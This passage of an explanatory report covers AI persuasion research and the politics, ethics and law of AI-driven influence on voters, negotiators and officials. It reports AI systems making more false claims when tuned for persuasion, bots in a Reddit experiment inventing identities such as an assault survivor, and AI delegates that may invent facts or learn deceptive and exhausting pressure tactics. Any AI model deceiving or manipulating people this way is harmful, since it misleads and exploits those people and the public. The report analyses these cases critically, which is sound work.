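The effects were much smaller at follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with an AI, a debater, a canvasser or a member of the public five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had heard the appeal for Save the Children got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' detectably affected how much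 of it they gave.

Anyone who promises a 13-point shift should therefore say when the conversations will happen. A shift that large would matter a great deal the day before an election, but most of it would be gone by election day if the conversations took place the previous winter. Repeating them might preserve the effect, but the researchers haven't tested that.

### More claims, more false ones

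In the *Science* study, fact-checking software that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

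In the *Nature* study, the chatbots were told to stick to the facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. A campaign therefore can't rely on such an instruction to keep a chatbot accurate, and the same consultant could give two clients products that differ quite a lot in accuracy.

The false claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. A campaign might therefore be able to insist on accuracy without losing much influence.

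Voters are unlikely to insist on accuracy. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, whether people felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the AI models were more accurate than the people they competed with and others were much less accurate, so a client should have someone check a sample of the consultant's actual conversations.

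### From a paid survey to a text message

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot without pay.

Several companies now sell such chatbots. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, the group Defend Our Courts, which supported Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and more than 10,000 replied, or about 1%.

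Vector Political, another vendor, has similar results. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) quotes one of its partners as saying that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So between 0.5% and 2% of recipients have conversations anything like those in the experiments.

The chatbot's effect in Wisconsin can be roughly estimated. If one in 25 of the 10,000 people who replied had switched their vote, as in the American experiment, the chatbot would have gained 400 votes, or one for every 2,750 texts. If the conversations took place a month before the election and two-thirds of the effect wore off, it would have gained about 130. The true figure could be higher, because undecided voters may be easier to move than the people in the experiment, or lower, because some of the replies were presumably requests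 to stop.

The group could have tested this by leaving a random tenth of its list untexted and then asking both the texted and untexted people how they voted. Reply counts and the election result can't settle the question. A campaign would lose little by running this test, since most of the people left out would have ignored the text anyway. As in the chip-trading game, the comparison has to include everyone who was offered the AI, not just those who used it.

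### Letters to state legislators

There is less evidence about officials. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Each email argued for a position on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing or taxes. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model that had learned from the students' letters, wrote the rest.

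Kreps and Kriner report in a Brookings article that the response rates differed by just 2% overall and not at all on three of the six issues. They conclude that legislators could be vulnerable to misuse of the technology.

This supports a limited version of the claim about messages, that a machine can write a letter that an office treats much like a constituent's. It doesn't show whether either kind of letter changes a decision, because an office can reply politely without anyone weighing the letter's argument. To test for an effect on votes, the researchers would have had to send no letters to a randomly chosen group of legislators and compare that group's votes with those of the legislators who received letters.

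Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so repeating the experiment might show no gap. But legislators' staff now know that anyone can produce a thousand letters in an afternoon, and they may give less weight to all letters, including real ones. Legislators use letters partly to judge how many constituents care about an issue, and fabricated letters make that harder. Fabricated public comments cause the same problem for regulators.

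### What an AI lobbying firm offers

Fed10 calls itself "a legislative consulting firm staffed by AI agents" in its vendor directory listing, Bilarna's *Fed10*. It offers to monitor every bill in the United States and flag threats to a client's business within seconds. This is useful work that a language model can plausibly do well, but it involves reading bills, not changing anyone's vote.

A client can test a bill-monitoring service before paying for it by giving it all the bills from a past legislative session and comparing the ones it flags with those the client's own lawyers had thought important. The client should count false alarms as well as missed bills, because a service could avoid missing any by flagging everything.

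Other work an AI lobbying firm might do needs different tests. If the firm drafts an amendment, a lawyer can judge whether the text would do what the client wants. Adoption is a poor measure, because the legislature might have adopted something similar anyway.

A list of legislators to call comes closest to a claim that the AI can steer votes, and its value is easy to misjudge. Suppose an AI names ten legislators, the client calls all ten, and nine vote the client's way. If those nine already agreed with the client, the AI correctly predicted their votes, but the calls didn't change them. The client needed the names of legislators whose votes a call might change. To test whether the lists have any value, the client could call a random half of the names on each list and compare how the two halves vote. With ten names per bill, this would take dozens of bills.

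Human lobbyists' records have the same weakness. If lobbyists mostly meet legislators who already tend to agree with them, those legislators will vote the way the lobbyists want more often than others do, even if the meetings change no votes.

### Why officials aren't like survey participants

Nobody argued the other side in the conversations that produced the 13-point effect, so it doesn't show that an AI that beats debating champions can persuade a deputy minister, as a consultant might claim. An official deciding on a safety rule hears from industry, consumer groups and colleagues, and each of them can have its own AI. Much of the advantage of making 37 claims would presumably disappear if an opponent made 37 in reply.

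An official also has staff who can check the claims. False claims did the AI no harm in the experiments because participants couldn't spot them and would never deal with it again. A lobbyist whose briefing turns out to be 30% wrong may not get another meeting. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, but even the better informed participants were ordinary members of the public who hadn't spent ten years working on the subject.

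Changing an official's mind may not change the decision either. A voter who changes their mind can vote differently, but a regulator has to give reasons that will survive a legal challenge, and a legislator may have to follow the party. In the five-actor safety-rule example, the outcome depended on several people's positions and weights, so persuading one of them could leave it unchanged. The decision may also come many months after the conversation, and in ordinary participants most of the effect had disappeared by then.

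The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, and an experienced lobbyist may have known an official for years.

Some differences from voters could make officials easier to influence. Officials are short of time and need information, which is what a language model supplies best, and a well-sourced briefing can save their staff days of work. One official's decision can matter more than thousands of votes, so even a small chance of changing it may be worth a great deal to a client. The voter experiments can't be used to estimate that chance.

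A campaign can base a consultant's fee on the difference between voters the consultant contacted and a random group it left alone. A client who wants to influence a single regulator has no comparison group. That client would do better to pay for work it can check, such as an accurate briefing or timely notice of a bill, and to pay nothing extra for a promise about what the regulator will decide.

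## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

Most people would call it fair to change a regulator's mind with an accurate briefing and manipulative to do it with a thousand forged letters. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about cases that a strategic advisor could easily produce.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats what counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. A footballer who feints left and runs right tricks a defender and does nothing wrong. An FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb is probably justified. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and more think it is wrong unless something about the situation excuses or outweighs it. Someone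 who defends bluffing may therefore mean that it isn't manipulation, or that it is acceptable manipulation.

### Influence the target can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision. Persuasion openly offers arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the person being coerced knows what is happening. Manipulation works because the target doesn't notice or doesn't understand the influence. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as guilt or a common bias, and are more effective when they know the particular target's weaknesses. But the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

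The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear what has to be hidden. A government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packs doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to add them, hoping smokers would turn to alcohol, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Similarly, a commissioner who reads a drug company's brief knows roughly what the company wants, but she doesn't know whose interests the brief serves if it comes from a patients' group that the company secretly runs.

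Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose an AI system messages a supplier's manager every morning to say that 40 people will lose their jobs if he doesn't sign. He knows what it is doing, and most people would still call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that if he can't resist, it has coerced him, and if he can but gives in, he has acted for a bad reason. This reply keeps their definition consistent but departs from how people use the word.

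The choice of definition matters in practice because some AI research uses the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of ways to warn users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. An auditor using that definition would not classify the daily messages as manipulation.

### Influence that leads people astray

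In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account, in which manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own view of the ideals, so a lobbyist who sincerely repeats a false statistic isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

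This account covers guilt trips, which make people feel guiltier than they should, whether or not they notice. It also explains how someone can manipulate by telling the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes really happened, but the listener ends up more afraid than the risk warrants.

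Susser and colleagues offer a counterexample. Suppose you love martinis, worry about your weight, and plan an evening of drinking that you agree is a bad idea. Your friends secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink. You have learned something true and made a better decision by your own standards. Susser and colleagues still say your friends manipulated you, because you would feel that they had made your decision for you.

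Nagging is also a problem for the 1996 account because it can work without giving anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion. In 2025, Noggle widened his account to say that manipulation works by causing a mistake, which can include acting against one's better judgment. The wider account counts a manager as manipulated if he signs to stop the messages while knowing he shouldn't, but not if he reasonably decides that peace and quiet is worth the extra cost.

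### Four factors for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues ask when an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They don't settle on one definition, but they identify four factors that a definition could use:

- **Incentive:** changing people's beliefs or behavior increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective.
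- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

All four criteria are hard to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and there is no agreed way to measure a language model's intent. People may be unaware of how a system was trained, how it chooses its outputs, or that they are dealing with AI at all, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Judging harm requires a guess about what someone would otherwise have believed and a view about which changes are bad.

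A definition of manipulation based only on incentive and intent would be too broad. It would include software that chooses math exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't. The students may also have asked for that change. But a definition that required all four factors would exclude the friends with the calorie articles, because they did no harm.

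Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave aside people who use AI to manipulate others. A strategic advisor has a principal, so intent is sometimes easy to establish, as when the principal orders fake letters. It is harder to establish when the principal asks the system only to obtain an approval and the system discovers that frightening messages work best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts that fit this case. Marcia Baron thinks people can be manipulative if they aim to get their way and are reckless about the means. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. On either view, principals can't excuse themselves by not asking how their AI gets results. The same goes for lies that a delegate tells without instructions.

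### What negotiators accept

In 1968, Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that a business bluff is like a bluff in poker and "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" (quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). In his view, the bluffer wrongs nobody because everyone knows the game. Koehn (1997), in *Business and Game-Playing*, rejects the analogy between business and games.

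Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, also rejects the argument that negotiators consent to lies, because people can join an activity without consenting to everything that may happen in it. If you accept a ride from someone who sometimes drives drunk, you haven't consented to their driving drunk. Strudler instead defends lies about reservation prices using assumption of risk, an idea borrowed from law. He imagines Puritanical Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to lies. The other players may still bluff him, because he knew the risk and it would be unfair to make them change the game.

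On this account, a lie is acceptable only if the person lied to knowingly and voluntarily took the risk and it is fair for them to bear it. Strudler thinks lies about a reservation price often qualify, especially when experienced negotiators meet once and have little chance of building trust. If one side honestly reveals its limit first, the other may push for a deal close to that limit, and both sides can protect themselves by lying about their limits. He doesn't extend this to lies told to naive people or to lies about important aspects of the deal, such as what the buyer is getting.

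Critics question how voluntary the risk is. Paolo could have stayed away from the poker table, but someone buying their first home can't easily avoid negotiating, and for many employees it is part of the job.

Lies about limits also tend to turn into lies about facts, as Strudler's example shows. A taxi driver in Madrid falsely told him that his ten boxes wouldn't fit in the taxi, apparently to start bargaining for a higher fare. Strudler believed him and rented a car instead, so the driver lost the customer. A negotiator can protect a limit without lying by refusing to discuss it.

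### Personal data and machines that never tire

Negotiators can know that the other side may bluff without accepting everything its AI can do. A supplier expects a buyer to study its offers and published prices. It probably doesn't expect the buyer's software to infer from the timing and wording of emails that the supplier's sales manager is exhausted or in debt, so it probably hasn't knowingly taken that risk. Making the supplier bear the risk would also be unfair if only the buyer has such software.

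If both companies use these tools and know it, the buyer has a better defense. That defense still doesn't clearly cover the manager, because the company took the risk but the inference is about an employee's private life.

An AI's stamina raises a separate problem. Two people who haggle until midnight both get tired, which limits how long either can keep up the pressure, but an AI can make its hundredth counteroffer as easily as its first. The encyclopedia cites Michael Cholbi's observation that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

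Whether an AI manipulates a counterpart by wearing her down with repeated offers depends partly on what she knows. If she thinks she is dealing with a person, she will wrongly assume that the other side is getting tired too, so the tactic counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. It doesn't under that account if she knows she is dealing with a machine, although she is just as tired. Philosophers who count pressure as manipulation would still object. Disclosing the AI solves only part of the problem, but an agreed limit on the number of offers, or an AI of her own, would help with the rest.

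### What officials can't accept for the public

Officials accept lobbying as part of the job. A commissioner knows that advocates choose facts that help their case, and she can allow for this or ask the other side. She has arguably accepted the risk of hearing one-sided arguments.

That doesn't extend to deceiving the commissioner, because Strudler's defense applies only when the person harmed chose to take the risk. If a company lies to her about a drug's side effects, most of the harm falls on patients, who never chose to take part and can't bluff back. However experienced she is, she has no authority to accept that risk for them.

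The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter ideal for persuasion in a democracy, under which people should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. Suppose a commissioner has written about the difficulty of supplying rural clinics, and a company that cares only about sales tells her, truthfully, that its drug doesn't need refrigeration. By Dowding's standard, this is improper if the company doesn't regard rural access as a reason for approval. That seems too strict, because the drug's storage needs are relevant to her duties, and the company's motives don't change what that fact means for patients.

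Deception can also succeed without fooling the official who has to act on it. The encyclopedia retells Joel Rudinow's story of a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. An agency that suspects 10,000 public comments are fake could be in a similar position if its rules require it to consider every comment.

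### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich experiment shows that a lot can go wrong even when people invite persuasion. On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, which had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). The researchers posted AI-written comments under several accounts without telling the forum's users or moderators.

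The Decoder counted 1,783 comments. Those tailored to a user's characteristics succeeded most often, at 18%, and users didn't notice the AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots also made up identities, including a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. iAfrica reports that the researchers told the models to disregard ethical concerns, falsely claiming that the users had consented.

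The users had agreed to hear opposing arguments from people who were honest about who they were, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. Someone who changes their mind after hearing from an assault survivor is treating that person's experience as evidence, and here the experience was made up. The users also had no chance to refuse to be studied or to refuse arguments that a machine had tailored to them. All three accounts count this as manipulation, unless a definition requires proof that each user was worse off.

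The researchers argued that the question mattered enough to society to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that a realistic test required people not to know about the AI. They told the moderators afterward and called this a disclosure step. The university also defended the study as socially important, although its ethics committee had issued a formal warning.

The argument about realism has some force, because participants in the last section's experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them. But it can't justify inventing an assault survivor, because the researchers could have tested undisclosed AI without false life stories. They could also have avoided experimenting on the forum's users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same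 forum's posts. That test is less realistic, since no user replies.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist, told Horizons that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't binding. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

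### Five cases

The table applies the three accounts to cases that a strategic advisor might produce. The second account is Noggle's 1996 version.

| Case | Is it hidden influence? | Does it make someone fall short of an ideal? | What do the four factors suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer refuses to reveal its reservation price | No. The seller knows that the buyer has a limit and is keeping it secret | No. The seller lacks a fact but gains no false belief | Not manipulation. The buyer has an incentive and an intent, but sellers expect this secrecy |
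| A company fits a truthful argument to a commissioner's published concerns | No, if she knows who is making the argument and what they want | No, if the company thinks the argument is sound | Not manipulation. The influence is intended but open |
| A buyer invents a rival offer | Yes. The seller sees the pressure but not that it is fake | Yes. The seller gains a false belief | Manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a form of it |
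| A buyer times a low offer for a day when software infers that the seller is in distress | Yes. The seller doesn't know why the offer came that day | Unclear. The offer is real, and the distress may be justified | Covert and intended, but the harm depends on what the seller would otherwise have done |
| A company invents citizens who write to an agency | Yes. The agency doesn't know who is writing | Yes. The agency gains false beliefs about public opinion | Manipulation. Much of the harm falls on the public |

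The accounts agree on four of the five cases, though small changes to the facts can alter the result. The buyer would be trying to create a false belief if it lied about its reservation price instead of keeping quiet. If the company hid its role in the argument to the commissioner, its influence would no longer be open.

The invented rival offer is clearly manipulation, but people disagree about whether it is wrong. Carr's poker analogy seems to allow it. Strudler defends lies about a reservation price but not lies about important aspects of the deal. A fake rival offer falls somewhere between the two, because it doesn't misdescribe the goods but is a specific factual claim that the seller usually can't check. Neither argument can defend the invented citizens, because the agency isn't bargaining with the public, and the public never accepted the risk of being bluffed.

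The accounts disagree most about the offer timed to distress. Susser and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a leaked 2017 Facebook document reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless". Facebook denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues say it would be manipulative beyond any doubt. But a recently widowed homeowner might welcome a quick offer, even a low one, and might make the same choice a month later. On Noggle's newer account, it would matter whether she sold against her own better judgment.

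### Is private profiling wrong if every message is true?

One argument against using a person's inferred fears to choose which true facts to show them is that they can't correct for the selection. Suppose a company has ten true facts about a proposed rail line. Its software infers that an official is unusually afraid of accidents, so the company sends her only the two facts about crashes. She can allow for a lobbyist's known bias, but she doesn't know the company has detected her fear, so she can't allow for a selection based on it.

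A second argument concerns respect. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. A private profile helps the sender find the reasons that will work on a particular person. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence is more concerning the more closely it targets a person's weaknesses, because it takes away some of that person's control over their own decisions.

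They also call Cambridge Analytica's methods manipulative, whether or not those methods changed many votes. They define a manipulative practice as one that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Ordinary political profiling is harder to call manipulative by that definition, because information about a person added so little to the chatbots' effect in the *Science* study. But that result is an average over whole conversations about politics, and we can infer little from it about the effect of an offer timed to someone's worst day.

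On the other hand, everyone who is good at persuasion forms a picture of the listener. Tommy Thompson's understanding of Khrushchev helped resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it would be odd to say he wronged Khrushchev by using it without permission. A ban on all private profiling would also rule out a negotiator's notes on what a supplier seems to want, which can lead to a trade that benefits both sides.

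Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, profiling is wrong if the profiler takes data it has no right to or breaks a confidence, and a truthful message adds no further wrong. One advantage of this view is that an auditor can check where the data came from. But it does not easily explain why many people would object to an offer timed to exploit distress that is obvious from someone's public posts, since that information was not wrongly obtained.

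These objections rule out a blanket ban, but they don't justify every use of a profile. Thompson worked out what Khrushchev needed from an agreement, which any good agreement had to take into account. But a seller's exhaustion doesn't affect what the machine is worth, and an official's private fears don't affect whether a rule serves the public. A profile that draws on such things helps the principal win for reasons that shouldn't influence the decision, even if every message is true.

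A principal can test for manipulation by asking whether telling the target why it chose a message would spoil the message's effect. A company can safely tell a commissioner that it is writing about rural clinics because she has written about them. A buyer would probably lose the deal if it told a seller that it was calling at night because its software predicted the seller would be too tired to argue. The buyer can apply this test without revealing its reservation price, because it would only have to explain why it chose this message and this moment.

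## Checking what the law and AI companies' rules allow

A buyer who uses software to pick the hour when a seller is most tired may be manipulating her without breaking any law. Most legal rules on influence cover false statements, personal data or paid contact with officials, and very few cover how someone decided what to say.

### Lies in a negotiation

Under US law, a false statement in a negotiation is generally fraud if it concerns a material fact, the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and the other side reasonably relies on it and loses money. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. A claim like "This is a great machine" is usually considered sales talk rather than fraud.

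Inventing a rival offer can be fraud, even if business resembles poker, as Carr argued. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else had offered a higher rent.

Lawyers must also follow professional rules. Most US states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to outsiders about the law or a material fact. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, notes that the rule still "permits a degree of guile". Under the rule's official comment, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. Neither is the existence of an undisclosed principal, unless hiding it would be fraud.

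*Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) gives an example of a lie that breaks the rule, in which a lawyer says a benefit will cost an employer $100 per employee, knowing it will cost only $20. Lawyers also can't misstate how much insurance coverage is available, or settle a case without revealing that the client has died, according to *Office of the General Counsel*, a commentary on the rule.

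People disagree about whether lying about a client's bottom line is allowed. The comment seems to allow it, but Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* points out that the comment's word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. It also cites two ABA ethics opinions for the view that a party's actual bottom line is a material fact.

An auditor can't assume that every lie PieArena counted is illegal. Lying about one's own bargaining limit may be an acceptable bluff, even for a lawyer, but inventing a boss's approval probably isn't.

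Rule 4.1(a) covers only statements the lawyer knows are false, so a lawyer whose AI delegate makes up a market price might not be breaking it, though the duties to supervise and to be competent still apply. Fraud law is stricter, because recklessness can be enough. A company that uses its delegate after seeing it invent facts in tests would have trouble arguing that it was just unlucky.

### Building a profile of a person

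Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a note that a supplier's sales manager gives in late in the day is personal data, but the supplier's lowest price is not. Using software to predict a person's behavior, preferences or performance at work is profiling under the same law. It covers companies established in the EU and many outside it that monitor people there, and it protects officials as well as private citizens. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

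A company needs a legal basis to profile someone. A buyer would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires showing that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose. This is fairly easy to show for a record of the offers a manager has made at work, but much harder for a guess that he is in debt.

EU law gives stronger protection to data about health, political opinions, religion and trade union membership. A company generally can't use such data unless the person has explicitly consented or clearly made it public, or another specific exception applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that could indirectly reveal a sensitive trait. A company therefore takes less legal risk by using political views that a commissioner has published than by using views that its software infers from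 who her friends are.

The regulation also requires the company to tell people what it is doing with their data. If it collects the data from other sources, it must normally tell them within a month, or when it first contacts them if that is earlier. A buyer might try to use an exception that applies when telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of the profile, but it doesn't cover data the company gets directly from the person, such as the manager's own emails. The manager can also ask for a copy of his data and object to the profiling.

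These duties are awkward for anyone using an opponent model, which loses much of its value if the other side can read it. A reviewer should ask whether the advisor needs to model the person at all, since a model of the company's interests is often enough and raises fewer legal problems. The reviewer should also check the current text of the GDPR, because the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025.

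### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and the European Commission issued guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the law. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the guidelines list several conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

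The first condition is that the system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Under the guidelines, personalization isn't manipulative in itself, so choosing a true argument to suit the reader alone doesn't meet this condition.

The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior. Because an effect is enough, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. A principal who asks the system only to obtain an approval may therefore be responsible if it learns to do so with deceptive messages.

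The system must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for one official, because nobody can observe what she would have decided without the message.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person who was manipulated, which matters most when the target is a regulator.

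| Condition | A buyer's AI times a low offer for a manager's worst day | A drug company's AI sends a regulator false safety data | A drug company's AI picks true facts that suit a regulator's published concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Arguable, since the offer is real but the reason for its timing is hidden | Yes | No |
| Distorted behavior | Arguable | Yes, if she relies on the data | No, the facts inform her decision |
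| Impaired decision | Possible, if he was too tired to weigh the offer | Yes, unless her staff catch the error | No |
| Significant harm | Unlikely if his company merely pays somewhat more | Likely, if patients take an unsafe drug | Unlikely |
| Probable result | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |

So the ban will rarely protect a corporate negotiator, because a poor deal usually isn't a significant harm. It could protect the public when someone deceives a regulator. A separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban might protect a manager in severe financial trouble, but it also requires significant harm.

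Both bans cover AI systems that use these techniques, but it is unclear whether that includes an AI that only recommends them. If the advisor suggests the false safety data and an employee emails it, the company could argue that the employee, not the AI, deceived the recipient. This argument would be weak if the advisor also wrote the email.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the bans. The bans would therefore probably not cover a European intelligence agency's version of the CIA's virtual leaders.

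### Voters, chatbots and the duty to disclose

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A chatbot that texts undecided voters, like the one in Wisconsin, would probably be high-risk in Europe.

The high-risk rules exempt systems whose output doesn't reach voters directly, such as tools for organizing a campaign. An advisor that tells campaign staff which districts to visit would therefore usually fall outside the rules. An advisor that predicts how legislators will vote on a bill usually would too, because a legislative vote isn't an election or referendum.

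The Act's disclosure rules distinguish an advisor from a delegate even more clearly. If an AI deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a delegate that emails a supplier, but not an advisor that drafts an email for the buyer to send.

One disclosure duty can apply to an AI that only advises. The Act requires anyone using an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines this as a system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's face or voice. If an advisor watches a video call and tells the buyer that the seller looks ready to give in, the buyer has to tell the seller that the system is running. The duty doesn't apply if the advisor draws the same conclusion from the seller's written offers.

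The EU changed several of the Act's deadlines in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives July 27 as the date it took effect. The main dates for strategic advisors are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The bans on manipulative and exploitative AI |
| August 2, 2026 | The duties to disclose chatbots, delegates and emotion recognition, and national authorities' enforcement powers |
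| December 2, 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2 |
| December 2, 2027 | The duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes |

The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, confirms that the Omnibus did not delay the main disclosure duties. But enforcement may start later than the duties do, because Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only when member states have set up their authorities. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists the two December dates.

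### Lobbying, foreign agents and political ads

The main US federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, applies only when someone contacts officials. A person counts as a lobbyist if a client pays them for services that include more than one such contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client over three months. Registration also depends on how much money is involved. An AI that only advises doesn't contact officials, so it doesn't trigger the law.

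Preparation counts as lobbying if it is meant for use in a contact, and AI can reduce the time people spend on it. Suppose a consultant works 100 hours for a client, including 5 hours talking to officials and 20 hours preparing for those talks. Lobbying takes up 25% of that time, so the consultant counts as a lobbyist. If an AI cuts the preparation to one hour, lobbying takes up only 6 of the remaining 81 hours, or about 7%. The consultant then falls below the threshold, even though the officials may hear the same arguments.

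Congress also defined a lobbyist as an individual, so it is unclear how the definition would apply to a firm like Fed10 if its AI agents wrote to legislators without a human lobbyist. The law mainly covers direct contact with federal officials. Written comments filed in public proceedings and campaigns urging voters to write to Congress don't count as lobbying contacts.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act comes closer to covering advice. It requires people to register if they do certain kinds of work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal, including trying to influence US policy. It also covers political consultants, defined broadly enough to include people who advise others about US policy. A firm that uses AI to advise a foreign ministry on winning over Congress might therefore have to register even if it never contacts a legislator. The firm,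 not the AI, would have to register, and exemptions might apply. The law generally wouldn't apply to a ministry that ran the system in its own country.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers election ads and also messages designed to influence a law or regulation. Each ad must carry a label and identify who paid for it. A campaign can use personal data to target online ads only if the data was collected from the recipients themselves and they explicitly consented to its use for political ads. The campaign can't profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions.

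The regulation counts preparing a message as part of advertising, so it can affect a company that is paid to write ads or choose who sees them. It doesn't cover a private forecast of how a minister will vote. It is less clear whether a confidential letter to that minister could count as an ad, though the rules are plainly aimed at more public messages. Google's *Platforms program policies* bar the use of its advertising platform products for EU political ads.

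### What the AI companies forbid

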